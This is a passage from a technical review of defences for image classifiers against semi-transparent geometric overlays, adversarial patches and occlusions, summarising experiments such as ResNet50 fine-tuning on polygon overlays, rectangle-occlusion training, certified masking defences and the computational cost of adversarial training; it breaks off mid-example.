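Most programs that train on overlaid images also include some clean ones, because a deployed classifier will mostly receive clean images. If a fraction q of the training images is clean, training minimizes q times the loss on clean images plus 1 − q times the loss on overlaid ones. A model trained with q = 0 could end up ignoring fine texture and other details that help on clean images but disappear under an overlay. If q is close to one, the model sees too few overlays to learn much about them.

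The program should also sample overlays independently of the image's class. If it put triangles mostly on pictures of dogs, the model could learn to predict "dog" from triangles.

The limit on opacity keeps the labels valid. Training keeps the original label for each blended image, which is reasonable when the object remains recognisable, but at opacity 1 a dense pattern may hide everything that identifies it. A model trained on such images can lower its loss only by guessing from whatever remains visible, such as a patch of grass or sky, or by memorising individual training images, and neither helps it recognise objects under overlays.

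A limit on opacity matters even more when the program searches for the worst overlay. More opacity usually raises the loss, so both worst-of-k selection and gradient search tend to pick the strongest overlays available. If the allowed range includes unreadable images, a search will produce them more often than random draws would.

In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) describe a practical way to set such limits. They wanted strong manipulations of the kind people use to get images past content filters, including overlays of icons, text and colour patterns. For each type, they searched for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one large model. If more than two of 50 sample images were unrecognisable, they moved to settings that reduced accuracy less. They then drew new values for every image from a range around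 the chosen settings, partly to keep models from overfitting to one exact version of the manipulation.

Checking 50 images is a fairly loose test. If 10% of the images were unrecognisable, a sample of 50 would still contain two or fewer about one time in nine. The suitable opacity limit also depends on the classes. Stimberg and colleagues merged 207 ImageNet classes into 16 broad groups for evaluation because even people struggle to tell apart more than 100 breeds of dog. An overlay that leaves a dog recognisable as a dog may hide the features that distinguish its breed, so training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes requires a lower opacity limit than training on ten classes or 16 broad groups.

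The human test by Zimmerli and colleagues suggests that most labels for easily distinguished classes stay valid even under dense hexagons at opacity 0.5.

### What the model could learn

A model can lower its loss on overlaid images by learning any of several things, some of which would work better than others on a new overlay.

The model might learn to discount the pattern. If it could work out the shapes, their colour and their opacity from the blended image, it could in effect reverse the blending:

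x = (x′ − αmc) / (1 − αm)

Removing a white shape at opacity 0.3 would return a pixel value of 0.44 to (0.44 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.2. A neural network could achieve a similar effect without this exact calculation by developing internal features that respond to the object and stay nearly the same when a regular tint covers it. This would resemble the filtering that Jabary and colleagues attribute to people. A model that could do this for any regular pattern would handle many overlays it had never seen.

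Alternatively, the model might learn to rely on the regions between the shapes, where the image is unchanged. This would work for shapes of any colour and opacity, as long as enough of the object stayed visible.

The least useful outcome is that the model learns only to recognise the overlays it was trained on. It could detect a particular arrangement of triangles in particular colours and apply a correction that works only for them. The model would then be highly accurate on the training overlays but lose that accuracy when the shapes or colours changed.

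These possibilities cannot be distinguished by testing on the training overlay, because each would produce high accuracy. The most useful measurement is accuracy on held-out overlays, whose settings were absent from training. Testers should change the shape, spacing and colour one at a time and then all together. If accuracy stays high with a new shape but falls with a new colour, for instance, the model has learned something that depends on colour.

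Two further tests would help to show whether a model discounts the overlay or uses the regions left visible. The first makes the shapes fully opaque, which removes everything underneath them. A model that depends on reversing the blend should then lose much of its accuracy, while one that uses the gaps should lose little. The second spreads a half-transparent tint over the whole image, which leaves no gaps but still allows the blend to be reversed. This test may be too easy to reveal much, because ordinary models already cope well with moderate changes in colour and brightness.

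Held-out tests are informative only if nothing else in training resembles them. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), a study of programs that detect faults in images, therefore trained two versions of a classifier. The first used the full training recipe, which included random zooming and brightness changes over the same ranges as the test perturbations. The second left these changes out. The researchers based their conclusions about robustness on the second version, although the first did better on unperturbed images. Overlay experiments need the same care with random colour changes, which many training programs apply by default.

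How different the held-out overlays should be from the training ones is partly a matter of judgement. Stimberg and colleagues held out three of their 22 manipulations, deliberately choosing ones that combine ideas from the other 19. Their held-out colour pattern, for example, is both an overlay and a colour change. A model can therefore pass by combining skills it has already learned, which makes the test less demanding than one that uses wholly new manipulations.

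### Fine-tuning ResNet50 on polygon overlays

The main direct evidence on overlay training comes from Zimmerli and colleagues, who fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50, meaning they continued training a model that had already finished its ordinary training. They allowed all of the model's weights to change. Training ran for three passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images in batches of 64, or about 56,000 updates per copy. Half of the images carried an overlay at opacity 0.25, so each copy was trained on about 1.8 million overlaid images.

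The versions differed only in the overlays:

| Version | Shapes in training | Colour schemes in training |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Triangles, four per row, two concentric copies | C1 |
| v2 | Triangles, four per row, two concentric copies | C1 and C2 |
| v3 | Random choice from 48 arrangements | C1 and C2 |

The arrangements for v3 combined 3, 4, 6 or 10 sides with 2, 4, 7 or 10 shapes per row and 2, 5 or 10 concentric copies. With two colour schemes, this makes 96 overlays, each of which would have appeared on roughly 19,000 images. The researchers chose overlays at random, although 96 is few enough that the program could have tried them all on an image and trained on the worst.

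The triangles in the first two versions are a mild overlay at this opacity, causing an ordinary ResNet50 to misclassify 33.7% of the images it otherwise got right. At opacity 0.5, the same triangles raised that to 92.2%, and hexagons in rows of seven raised it to 99.6%. The choice of triangles may come from Jabary, who compared 96 patterns on small CIFAR-10 images. He found that four shapes per row with two concentric copies did the most damage, while the number of sides made little difference.

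#### New shapes, spacings and opacities

The protection carried over well to two arrangements of shapes that none of the three fine-tuned versions had trained on. With pentagons in the familiar colour scheme C1, the attack success rate was 38.7% for the ordinary ResNet50 and below 16% for all three fine-tuned versions. With 20-sided polygons, five per row and three concentric copies, it was 46.8% for the ordinary model and below 16% for the fine-tuned ones.

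Attack success rates leave out images that a model misclassifies without an overlay, and the fine-tuned models made slightly more of these errors. Accuracy on the clean ImageNet validation set was 80.0% for the ordinary ResNet50 and between 75% and 77% for the fine-tuned versions. A fairer measure is the share of all images that a model classifies correctly both with and without the overlay. For the ordinary model, this is about 49% with pentagons and 43% with 20-sided polygons. For the fine-tuned versions, it is at least 63% with either shape, a net gain of at least 14 points for pentagons and 20 for 20-sided polygons.

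The overlays may not account for the entire drop in clean accuracy, since three more passes with different training settings could have lowered it on their own. Fine-tuning a copy of ResNet50 in the same way on clean images alone would have shown how much of the drop came from the extra training, but the researchers don't report doing this.

Changing the spacing or the number of concentric triangles also made little difference. The fine-tuned models had similar success rates with three triangles per row and with ten, although the row of ten was among the most damaging overlays for the ordinary model. With three concentric triangles, the ordinary model's success rate was 3.3 times that of the worst fine-tuned version. However, v3 was trained on overlays that included triangles in rows of ten and triangles with ten concentric copies, so good results with those two don't show that it can generalise.

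Zimmerli and colleagues also rotated the triangles by 45 degrees and found almost no loss of protection. They conclude that the models learned features that don't depend on rotation. But the rotated pattern fooled the ordinary ResNet50 on only 25.8% of images, the lowest rate in the comparison, probably because it left part of the picture uncovered. A rotated overlay that covered the whole image would be a better test.

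Training at opacity 0.25 also helped at higher opacities. According to the researchers, v1 did only slightly worse at 0.5 than at 0.25. The ten-class comparison with people supports this. The fine-tuned model in that test was v1, and the hexagons differed from its training triangles in shape, spacing and opacity at once. At opacity 0.5, it still made less than a fifth as many errors as the ordinary ResNet50.

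At opacity 0.5, v1 also slightly outperformed DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters and was trained on over 100 times as many images. For this one type of overlay, brief targeted training therefore achieved about as much as a much larger model and dataset. However, DINOv2-B wasn't trained specifically for overlays, and it is also robust to many other image changes.

The ten-class test is the strongest evidence that structural transfer still occurs at high opacity. The full ImageNet results for pentagons and 20-sided polygons probably come from weaker overlays, because the ordinary model failed on fewer than half of those images but on about nine in ten with similar patterns at opacity 0.5. A fine-tuned model might also make many more errors under strong hexagons when choosing among 1,000 classes than it did with ten.

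#### New colours

The fine-tuned models did worse with unfamiliar colours. Attacks succeeded more often against v1, which had trained only on colour scheme C1, under C2 and a third scheme, C3. Adding C2 to the training images produced a version, v2, that did well under both C1 and C2. All three versions did worse under C3, which none of them had seen, but the drop was smaller for v2 and v3 than for v1.

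Version v3 did best when everything changed together. The researchers tested pentagons and 20-sided polygons in colour scheme C3, with spacings and numbers of copies that no version had trained on. They report that v3 outperformed the others by a margin of 18%, without making clear whether they mean percentage points. (In that passage they call the model v4, but the description matches v3, and the study lists only three versions.)

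Training on two colour schemes instead of one reduced the damage from a third, so some robustness to colour transferred. Zimmerli and colleagues' conclusion that robustness to shape transfers but robustness to colour does not is therefore too strong about colour. They also conclude that models learn the two separately, but the evidence counts against a clean separation. Versions v2 and v3 trained on the same two colour schemes and differed only in the variety of shapes, yet v3 did better on new shapes in new colours. The more varied shapes may have helped the model to cope with an unfamiliar colour scheme, or only with the unfamiliar shapes. Testing v2 and v3 on familiar triangles in C3 would help to decide between these explanations.

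The results rule out that the models merely memorised one arrangement of triangles. The models are also unlikely to have relied only on the gaps between shapes, because the colour of a shape would then matter little. The successes and failures fit a model that has learned to discount shapes in particular colours, whatever their outline. Tests with opaque shapes or a uniform tint could confirm this, but nobody has published any.

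#### Limits of the experiment

The researchers trained each version once and don't report error bars. With 50,000 validation images, chance in the choice of images would move a 16% success rate by less than half a percentage point. Repeating the training with a different random order of images and overlays could change the results more. That variation probably doesn't explain the drop from 38.7% to below 16%, but it may explain small differences between the fine-tuned versions.

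The experiment also covers a narrow set of overlays. The evaluation uses only polygons from the same software that produced the training images, and leaves out the older circle pattern that was so damaging to the ordinary ResNet50. A 20-sided polygon looks much like a circle, so the training may also help against that pattern, but the pattern's layout and colours may differ.

More importantly, nobody searched for the overlays that would do the most damage to the fine-tuned models. One of Zimmerli and colleagues' questions was whether an attacker can always find a new overlay that defeats a model trained against overlays. Their results with C3 show that changing the colours is a promising way to find one. A handful of fixed test patterns can't answer the question, because an attacker could search thousands of combinations of colour, shape and spacing. The fine-tuned models' success rates are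 therefore best read as a measure of performance on typical overlays, and their worst-case performance could be much lower.

It is also unclear whether stronger models would gain as much as ResNet50, which had much room for improvement. SwinV2-L and DINOv2-G already withstand many overlays without special training, so fine-tuning could help them less. It could also damage abilities they gained from larger and more varied datasets.

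### A CLIP model without results and a discarded ResNet-50

Two other models belong to this line of work, but neither provides much evidence. The first is a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, an image-text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs with hCaptcha-style overlays. Jabary lists it among the software from his thesis, and it is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account sueszli. The short description there labels it "robustified" but omits accuracy figures and training details, such as overlay opacity or the share of clean images.

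The model's existence shows that someone has applied overlay training to a model of this type, but not that the training worked. Testers could compare it with the original CLIP model on clean photographs, the training overlays and held-out overlays. They should also include labels from outside ImageNet, because fine-tuning on a fixed list of classes could weaken CLIP's main attraction, its ability to recognise categories named in ordinary language.

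The second is the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Jabary left out of his benchmark because it performed poorly. He doesn't specify whether it was trained on overlays, small pixel perturbations or both, or whether it did badly on clean images, overlaid ones or both. The poor performance could have come from a mistake in the training settings rather than a limitation of the method, so the model is not a counterexample to the later success with ResNet-50.

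Jabary mentions his unsuccessful attempt at overlay training but gives no figures for it. Because the field has only one detailed experiment, this omission may make the method look more reliable than it is. Others may have discarded similar models without reporting them at all.

No one appears to have since repeated the ResNet50 fine-tuning, tried it on a newer model or replaced the random overlays with a search for harmful ones. Jabary tested overlays on a self-ensembled ResNet, which combines predictions from several of its layers, but self-ensembling mainly changes the model's design.

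## Training against patches and opaque occlusions

The ResNet50 experiment left open whether training on searched overlays would work better than training on random ones, and how the model would do against an attacker who also searches for overlays. Researchers have studied both questions for opaque patches, the well-researched attack most similar to overlays.

A classifier can succeed against a patch by ignoring it and relying on the rest of the image, because the patch is local and opaque. This is harder with an overlay, which extends across most of the image but leaves it partly visible.

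### Rectangular occlusion attacks

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, looked for one kind of training that would protect against several attacks with printed objects. These included patterned spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, stickers on stop signs, and patches like the one that Brown and colleagues placed beside a banana. All of them hide part of the image, so the researchers trained on a simplified version, a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixels. They compute the attack in three steps:

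1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, a few pixels at a time, and record the loss at each position.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle and leave the rest of the image alone.

Choosing the position first saves a lot of computation, because PGD runs once instead of once per position. However, the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for an optimised one.

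Even the grey search is slow. On a face image of 224 by 224 pixels, a rectangle of 100 by 50 has almost 900 possible positions in steps of five pixels, and each requires a run of the model. The researchers therefore also tried computing the gradient of the loss once, adding up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and testing only the 30 positions with the largest sums. They then train the model on the attacked images, as in ordinary adversarial training.

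Wu and colleagues compared the result with two defences designed for small perturbations. One was adversarial training with PGD on all pixels, including a version that raises the budget ε in stages. The other was randomised smoothing, which outputs the most frequent prediction across many copies of an image with random noise added (1,000 copies in this case).

On 40 photographs of stop signs with adversarial stickers optimised for 1,000 steps, the undefended classifier was right 25% of the time. The best version of ordinary adversarial training reached 42.5%, smoothing 62.5% and rectangle training 90.5%. Against strong spectacle-frame attacks, ordinary adversarial training stayed below 40% and smoothing below 20%, while rectangle training did far better. Both older defences held up much better against the small perturbations they were designed for, so they were probably weaker here because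 visible objects differ from those perturbations.

The researchers also tested patches of increasing size on photographs of ten people. The table gives the percentage of faces each classifier recognised. The training rectangles covered about 10% of the image.

| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
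| Adversarial, small perturbations | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
| Rectangles, 100×50, full search | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Squares, 70×70, full search | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| Squares, 70×70, shortcut | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

Protection extended to patches 50% larger than the training rectangles. When the patch covered 20% of the image, accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 92.2% across four versions of the training, although Wu and colleagues describe their models as highly robust even at that size. The shortcut gave both the best result, with squares, and the worst, with 100×50 rectangles, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the search method. When the patch covered 25% of the image, accuracy fell below 45% for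 every version.

A traffic-sign classifier trained with patches covering about 5% of the image still recognised 72.3% of signs when patches covered 20%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 51.1% and smoothing 48.8%.

These patch tests were fairly mild. The attacker designed one patch for all faces, using 27 photographs, and placed it at random. A patch designed for each image and placed where it does the most harm would probably cause more errors.

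Rectangle training also protected against other opaque shapes, including a large triangle, a group of triangles with a circle, and a heart covering 8% of the face. This resembles the transfer between polygon outlines that Zimmerli and colleagues found for overlays, although here the attacker also optimised the pixels inside each shape.

### Optimising the location and pixels together

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimise the patch's position as well as its pixels. At each step, the attack changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. It then tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the move that raises the loss most, if any does. A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction per step.

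The researchers trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Their patches covered 8 by 8 pixels of each 32 by 32 image, or 6.25% of its area. They made a new patch for every training image in 25 steps, and tested the trained models with up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points. The table shows accuracy without a patch and under the attack that tries all four directions.

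| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
| Random pixels, random location | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimised pixels, fixed location | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimised pixels, random location | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimised pixels, one direction per step | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
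| Optimised pixels, four directions per step | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on patches of random pixels gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. An 8-by-8 colour patch has 192 adjustable values, so a random one is very unlikely to resemble one an attacker has optimised. Training with the patch in a fixed location also failed once the attacker could move it.

The benefit of searching for a location is less clear than it looks in the table. Trying four directions takes five runs of the model per step instead of one, so that version also used much more computation. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 50 runs per image, random locations gave the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at 64.3%. This was higher than the 54.9% in the table, which took 125 runs. Using the computation for more pixel steps evidently helped more there than moving the patch. On GTSRB, trying one direction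 per step remained best, at 89.6%.

Testing with too few attack steps can also make a model look more accurate under attack than it is. The CIFAR-10 model in the table that was trained with random locations classified 81.9% of images correctly when the attacker took 100 steps, but only 42.8% when the attacker took 1,000.

#### Why clean accuracy did not fall

Rao and colleagues stress that their training didn't reduce clean accuracy, although adversarial training on small perturbations usually does. They suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images, and that the patches may even reduce overfitting. Training with random patches gave no robustness on CIFAR-10 but raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the most robust model. Most of the small gain may therefore come from more varied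 training images. Some of it may also be chance, since the researchers trained one model per method.

Keeping half of every training batch clean and barring patches from the central 10 by 10 pixels also helped to preserve clean accuracy. The researchers kept the centre clear so that patches wouldn't hide essential features, and they report a significant drop in accuracy without this rule. The result therefore applies to attackers who avoid the centre of the image, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

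Wu and colleagues allowed rectangles anywhere in the image. Clean accuracy barely changed on faces, but on traffic signs it fell from 98.7% to 92.5% for the version that did best against stickers, and to 95.8% for the version that used the shortcut. A rectangle can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another, whereas a face has more features to identify it by.

### Masks that guarantee a correct answer

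Adversarial training gives evidence only about attacks that have been tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular test image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtains such a proof by covering the patch with a mask, which is a plain opaque block. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries a grid of masks.

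The masks must be large enough for every possible patch to fit completely inside at least one of them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and the mask width w are:

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

w = p + s − 1

For example, a 39-by-39-pixel patch covers about 3% of a 224-by-224 image. Six mask positions per side give 36 masks, spaced 31 pixels apart and each 69 pixels wide. Three positions per side need only nine masks, but each is 100 pixels wide and hides a fifth of the image.

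The program classifies the image under each mask in turn and outputs the label if all the predictions agree. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds a second mask, trying each one in turn. If all the two-mask predictions match the prediction made with the first mask alone, the program outputs that label. If no minority prediction passes this test, it outputs the majority label.

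The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly, before an attack, under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image:

- At least one mask hides the whole patch, and the prediction under that mask is correct. The first round therefore can't agree on a wrong label.
- A wrong minority prediction fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
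- If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round under the mask that hides the patch, because no attacker-controlled pixels remain.

The output is therefore correct whatever the patch contains. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%, which is the share of test images for which the guarantee holds against any square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels and still treats the original method as the state of the art for single-label images.

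#### Training on the defender's own masks

The proof holds for any classifier, but certified accuracy depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. A grid of 36 masks produces 666 one-mask and two-mask versions of each image, and the classifier must label all of them correctly for the image to be certified. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their classifiers on images with randomly hidden blocks, a technique called Cutout.

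*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* reports that the double-masking defence certified only 4.8% of GTSRB images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a small network. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border, but between 50% and 59% with the four central masks. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the mask hides their digits.

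The researchers' remedy was to train the classifier on the same pairs of masks that the defence uses later:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ [ L(θ, x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ, y) ]

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are 0 under the two masks and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixelwise multiplication. The program draws one mask uniformly at random from all 36. It draws the other from the 16 central masks half of the time and from all 36 otherwise, so the second mask is central about 72% of the time. The objective is an average over mask pairs, with no search for the worst pair.

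Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network. With the defence switched on, clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7% for the ResNet-50 and from 93.8% to 93.2% for the small network. Under patches optimised for each image, the defended ResNet-50 was right 85.7% of the time, up from 74.6% before the new training. But those patches targeted the classifier without its defence, so the certified 60.0% is the safer measure of accuracy against a determined attacker.

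The training succeeds because the defender chooses the masks. When a mask hides the patch, it removes every pixel the attacker controls. The classifier then only has to handle plain blocks of a known size in 36 known positions. The defender can create these images during training and check all 666 combinations for each labelled test image. Nobody can check every possible patch this way, so training against patches themselves relies on an approximate search.

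However, the classifier may not need to train on the exact positions. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of choosing masks for training. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, with patches covering 3% of the image, certified accuracy was 58.1% with ordinary Cutout and 58.3% with random draws from the defence's own masks.

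Choosing the most harmful masks worked better, raising certified accuracy to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. Saha and colleagues first found the mask that caused the highest loss, then the second mask that added most to it. This took 71 runs of the model on the 36-mask grid, instead of the 666 needed to test every pair, and starting with larger masks reduced it to 26. With nine masks and a ResNet, testing every pair instead of using the quicker search raised certified accuracy only from 51.2% to 51.6%.

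The traffic-sign study compares its training method only with ordinary training, which uses no masked images. The 55-point gain therefore shows that training on masked signs helps, but not how much of that gain Cutout would have achieved. The preference for central masks could also matter more on signs than on ImageNet photographs.

### An architecture that ignores hidden regions

Some researchers argue that the better solution is a network that tolerates occlusion by design. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) uses a compositional network, which replaces the final layers of an ordinary network with a statistical model of how each object's parts fit together. For each region of the image, the network compares how well the features match the object with how well they match a general model of whatever might block it. If the features match the occluder model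 better, the network leaves that region out of its decision. The researchers built the occluder model from photographs without the target objects, and didn't train on adversarial patches.

They compared this compositional network with VGG16, an older standard network, trained with and without patches. Black-box attacks placed patches covering up to 10% of the image on object photographs from the PASCAL3D+ dataset. One attack succeeded on 91.6% of the images that the ordinary VGG16 had classified correctly. Its success rate was 34.2% against the patch-trained VGG16 and 7.8% against the compositional network. A second attack had success rates of 99.6%, 75.4% and 18.0%, respectively. The compositional network was also more accurate on clean images than the patch-trained VGG16, at 98.2% compared with 96.0%.

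Traffic signs were much harder for the compositional network. Its clean accuracy on GTSRB was only 61.7%, compared with 95.5% for the patch-trained VGG16, because it confused signs that share a shape and colour. Cosgrove and colleagues raised this to 93.0% by fine-tuning the network's parts and using an ordinary network whenever that network was confident, but the combined model lost much of the compositional network's advantage in robustness. The first attack succeeded on 64.4% of images against the combined model, compared with 79.9% against the patch-trained network, and the second on 75.8%, compared with 79.4%.

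The comparison also favours the compositional network somewhat. The patch-trained VGG16 trained on randomly placed patches, a weaker attack than those in the test, because the researchers thought training on the stronger attacks would take too much computation. They also didn't test white-box attacks, in which the attacker could use the compositional network's gradients to make a patch resemble part of another object. The results support the architecture as an alternative to patch training for distinct objects and black-box attackers, but not yet as a general replacement.

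### Object detectors and patterned clothing

An object detector finds and labels the objects in an image. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors to find people wearing adversarial clothing, which has an optimised pattern over most of its surface. One kind of pattern repeats like wallpaper. It is the closest of these attacks to a geometric overlay, although it is opaque and covers only the person.

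Their method adds two perturbations to each training image. The first is a patch, which each object has a 50% chance of receiving at a random place. The program divides the patch into 64 cells and keeps the half where the loss gradient is largest. Within these cells, a pixel value can change by up to 64 on a 0–255 scale, so some of the object usually remains visible. The second is faint noise across the whole image, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The program updates both perturbations and the detector's weights from the same gradient calculation, so the method needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

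The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. All the models are versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

| Training | Printed patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
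| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected cells and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Square patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing and didn't even help against printed patches. Adding faint noise helped greatly with printed patches, but against clothing the combination did worse than noise alone. The large improvement came when the program broke the patch into the most vulnerable cells. Choosing half of the cells at random gave only 14.2 on the repeating pattern, so scattering the perturbation wasn't enough by itself. (The paper also gives 63.3 for the repeating pattern with selected cells, without explaining the difference from 60.2.)

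Li and colleagues also tested a simpler approach to large patterns, which was to train on larger patches. Doubling the patch's width lowered the detector's score from 50.8 to 24.6 on the repeating pattern and from 78.3 to 63.4 on printed patches. They suspect that the larger patches destroyed too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The benefit also varied between detectors. After the same kind of training, DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, reached 56.8 on the camouflage pattern and 16.8 on the repeating one. FCOS, another standard detector, did better on the repeating pattern (55.1) than on the camouflage pattern (26.0).

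### What carries over to overlays

None of these studies tested its models on half-transparent overlays, so any lesson for overlays is indirect. The most useful comparison is probably with the plain masks in certified defences, which, like overlays, have only a few settings. Training on random masks already worked fairly well, and choosing the most harmful masks added about four points of certified accuracy for the vision transformer and six for a ResNet. Searching for harmful overlays might bring a similar improvement over random ones, and the gain could be larger because an attacker can vary an overlay's colour, opacity and shape as well as its position.

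Developers can also apply the stronger tests to overlay-trained models by searching for harmful overlays. The drop from 81.9% to 42.8% when the attacker took more steps shows how misleading an easy test can be.

Patch training left clean accuracy intact, but this is less likely to hold for a pattern that covers the whole image, because the result depended on keeping the centre of each image clear. Clean accuracy did fall in the ResNet50 experiment.

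The masking guarantee fails for a similar reason. A single block large enough to hide a grid of circles would hide the photograph too. A program could instead mask only the circles, but it would first have to find them, and a dense grid might leave too little of the object visible.

Compositional networks have the same difficulty, because they need enough uncovered regions to recognise the object. When Cosgrove and colleagues divided the same total area among eight patches instead of one, the attack's success rate against their network rose from 7.8% to 49.2%. An overlay divides its area among many more shapes. Its transparency might help by leaving some of the object's features intact, but the network might also treat the tinted regions as occluded and discard information it could have used.

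## What adversarial training costs

Training a classifier on overlays found by searching for harmful ones might protect it better than training on randomly chosen overlays, but the search takes computation, and either kind of training can make the classifier worse at ordinary photographs. Researchers have measured these drawbacks mainly for small perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget. Some come from the training procedure and would be similar for overlays. Others arise because the attacker can change every pixel separately, which an overlay doesn't allow.

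### Computation

Each update in ordinary training takes one forward pass, which computes the network's predictions on a batch of images, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. PGD needs another pair for every step of its search, so training with K steps takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, or 11 when K is 10. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) similarly estimate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

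A random overlay adds no passes. Choosing the worst of k random overlays adds k forward passes but no backward passes, which take roughly twice as much computation as forward passes. The table uses that ratio to compare the methods.

| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Computation (ordinary training = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or one random overlay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
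| Worst of 3 random overlays | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Worst of 10 random overlays | 11 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 10-step PGD on pixels | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10-step gradient search over an overlay's colour and opacity | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A gradient search over two overlay settings takes as many passes as one over 150,000 pixel values, because the network has to process the whole image either way. With half the images left clean, as in the ResNet50 experiment, a ten-step search takes about 6 times as much computation as ordinary training instead of 11. Drawing the shapes adds little computation because the program can render each pattern once and store it.

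#### Single-step shortcuts and catastrophic overfitting

Researchers have tried to avoid the long search. Shafahi and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass twice, once to update the weights and once to improve the perturbation, and repeated every batch several times so the perturbation could build up. Li and colleagues used the same idea to train detectors. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, returned to FGSM but started its single step from a random point within the budget.

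Both shortcuts can work well. In the survey by Bai and colleagues, the first reaches a robust accuracy of 46.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% with PGD. The second reaches 43.4% on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255.

Single-step training can also fail without warning, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. A model's accuracy under PGD may rise for many passes through the data and then drop to almost zero within one, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

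It happens because FGSM relies on the loss rising all the way to the edge of the budget. But training on FGSM examples can make the loss curve sharply near the images, as Bai and colleagues explain. Suppose the loss on one image climbs from 0.5 to 3 halfway to the edge, then falls to 0.4 at the edge. FGSM goes to the edge in one step and produces a harmless image, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak.

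Developers can detect the collapse by running PGD on a few batches during training, then restore the last good weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) try to prevent it by penalising models whose gradients point in different directions within the budget, although this takes extra computation.

Random overlays can't cause this kind of collapse, because the program doesn't use gradients to choose them. Choosing the worst of several overlays is also safe, because the program measures the loss on each one directly. A one-step gradient search over colour and opacity could fail the same way FGSM does, but nobody appears to have tested one.

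### Accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training on small perturbations usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that the task itself can put robustness and accuracy in conflict. Another explanation is that the training is imperfect and better methods will remove the loss.

#### A task where no classifier can be both accurate and robust

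Their example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally likely. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

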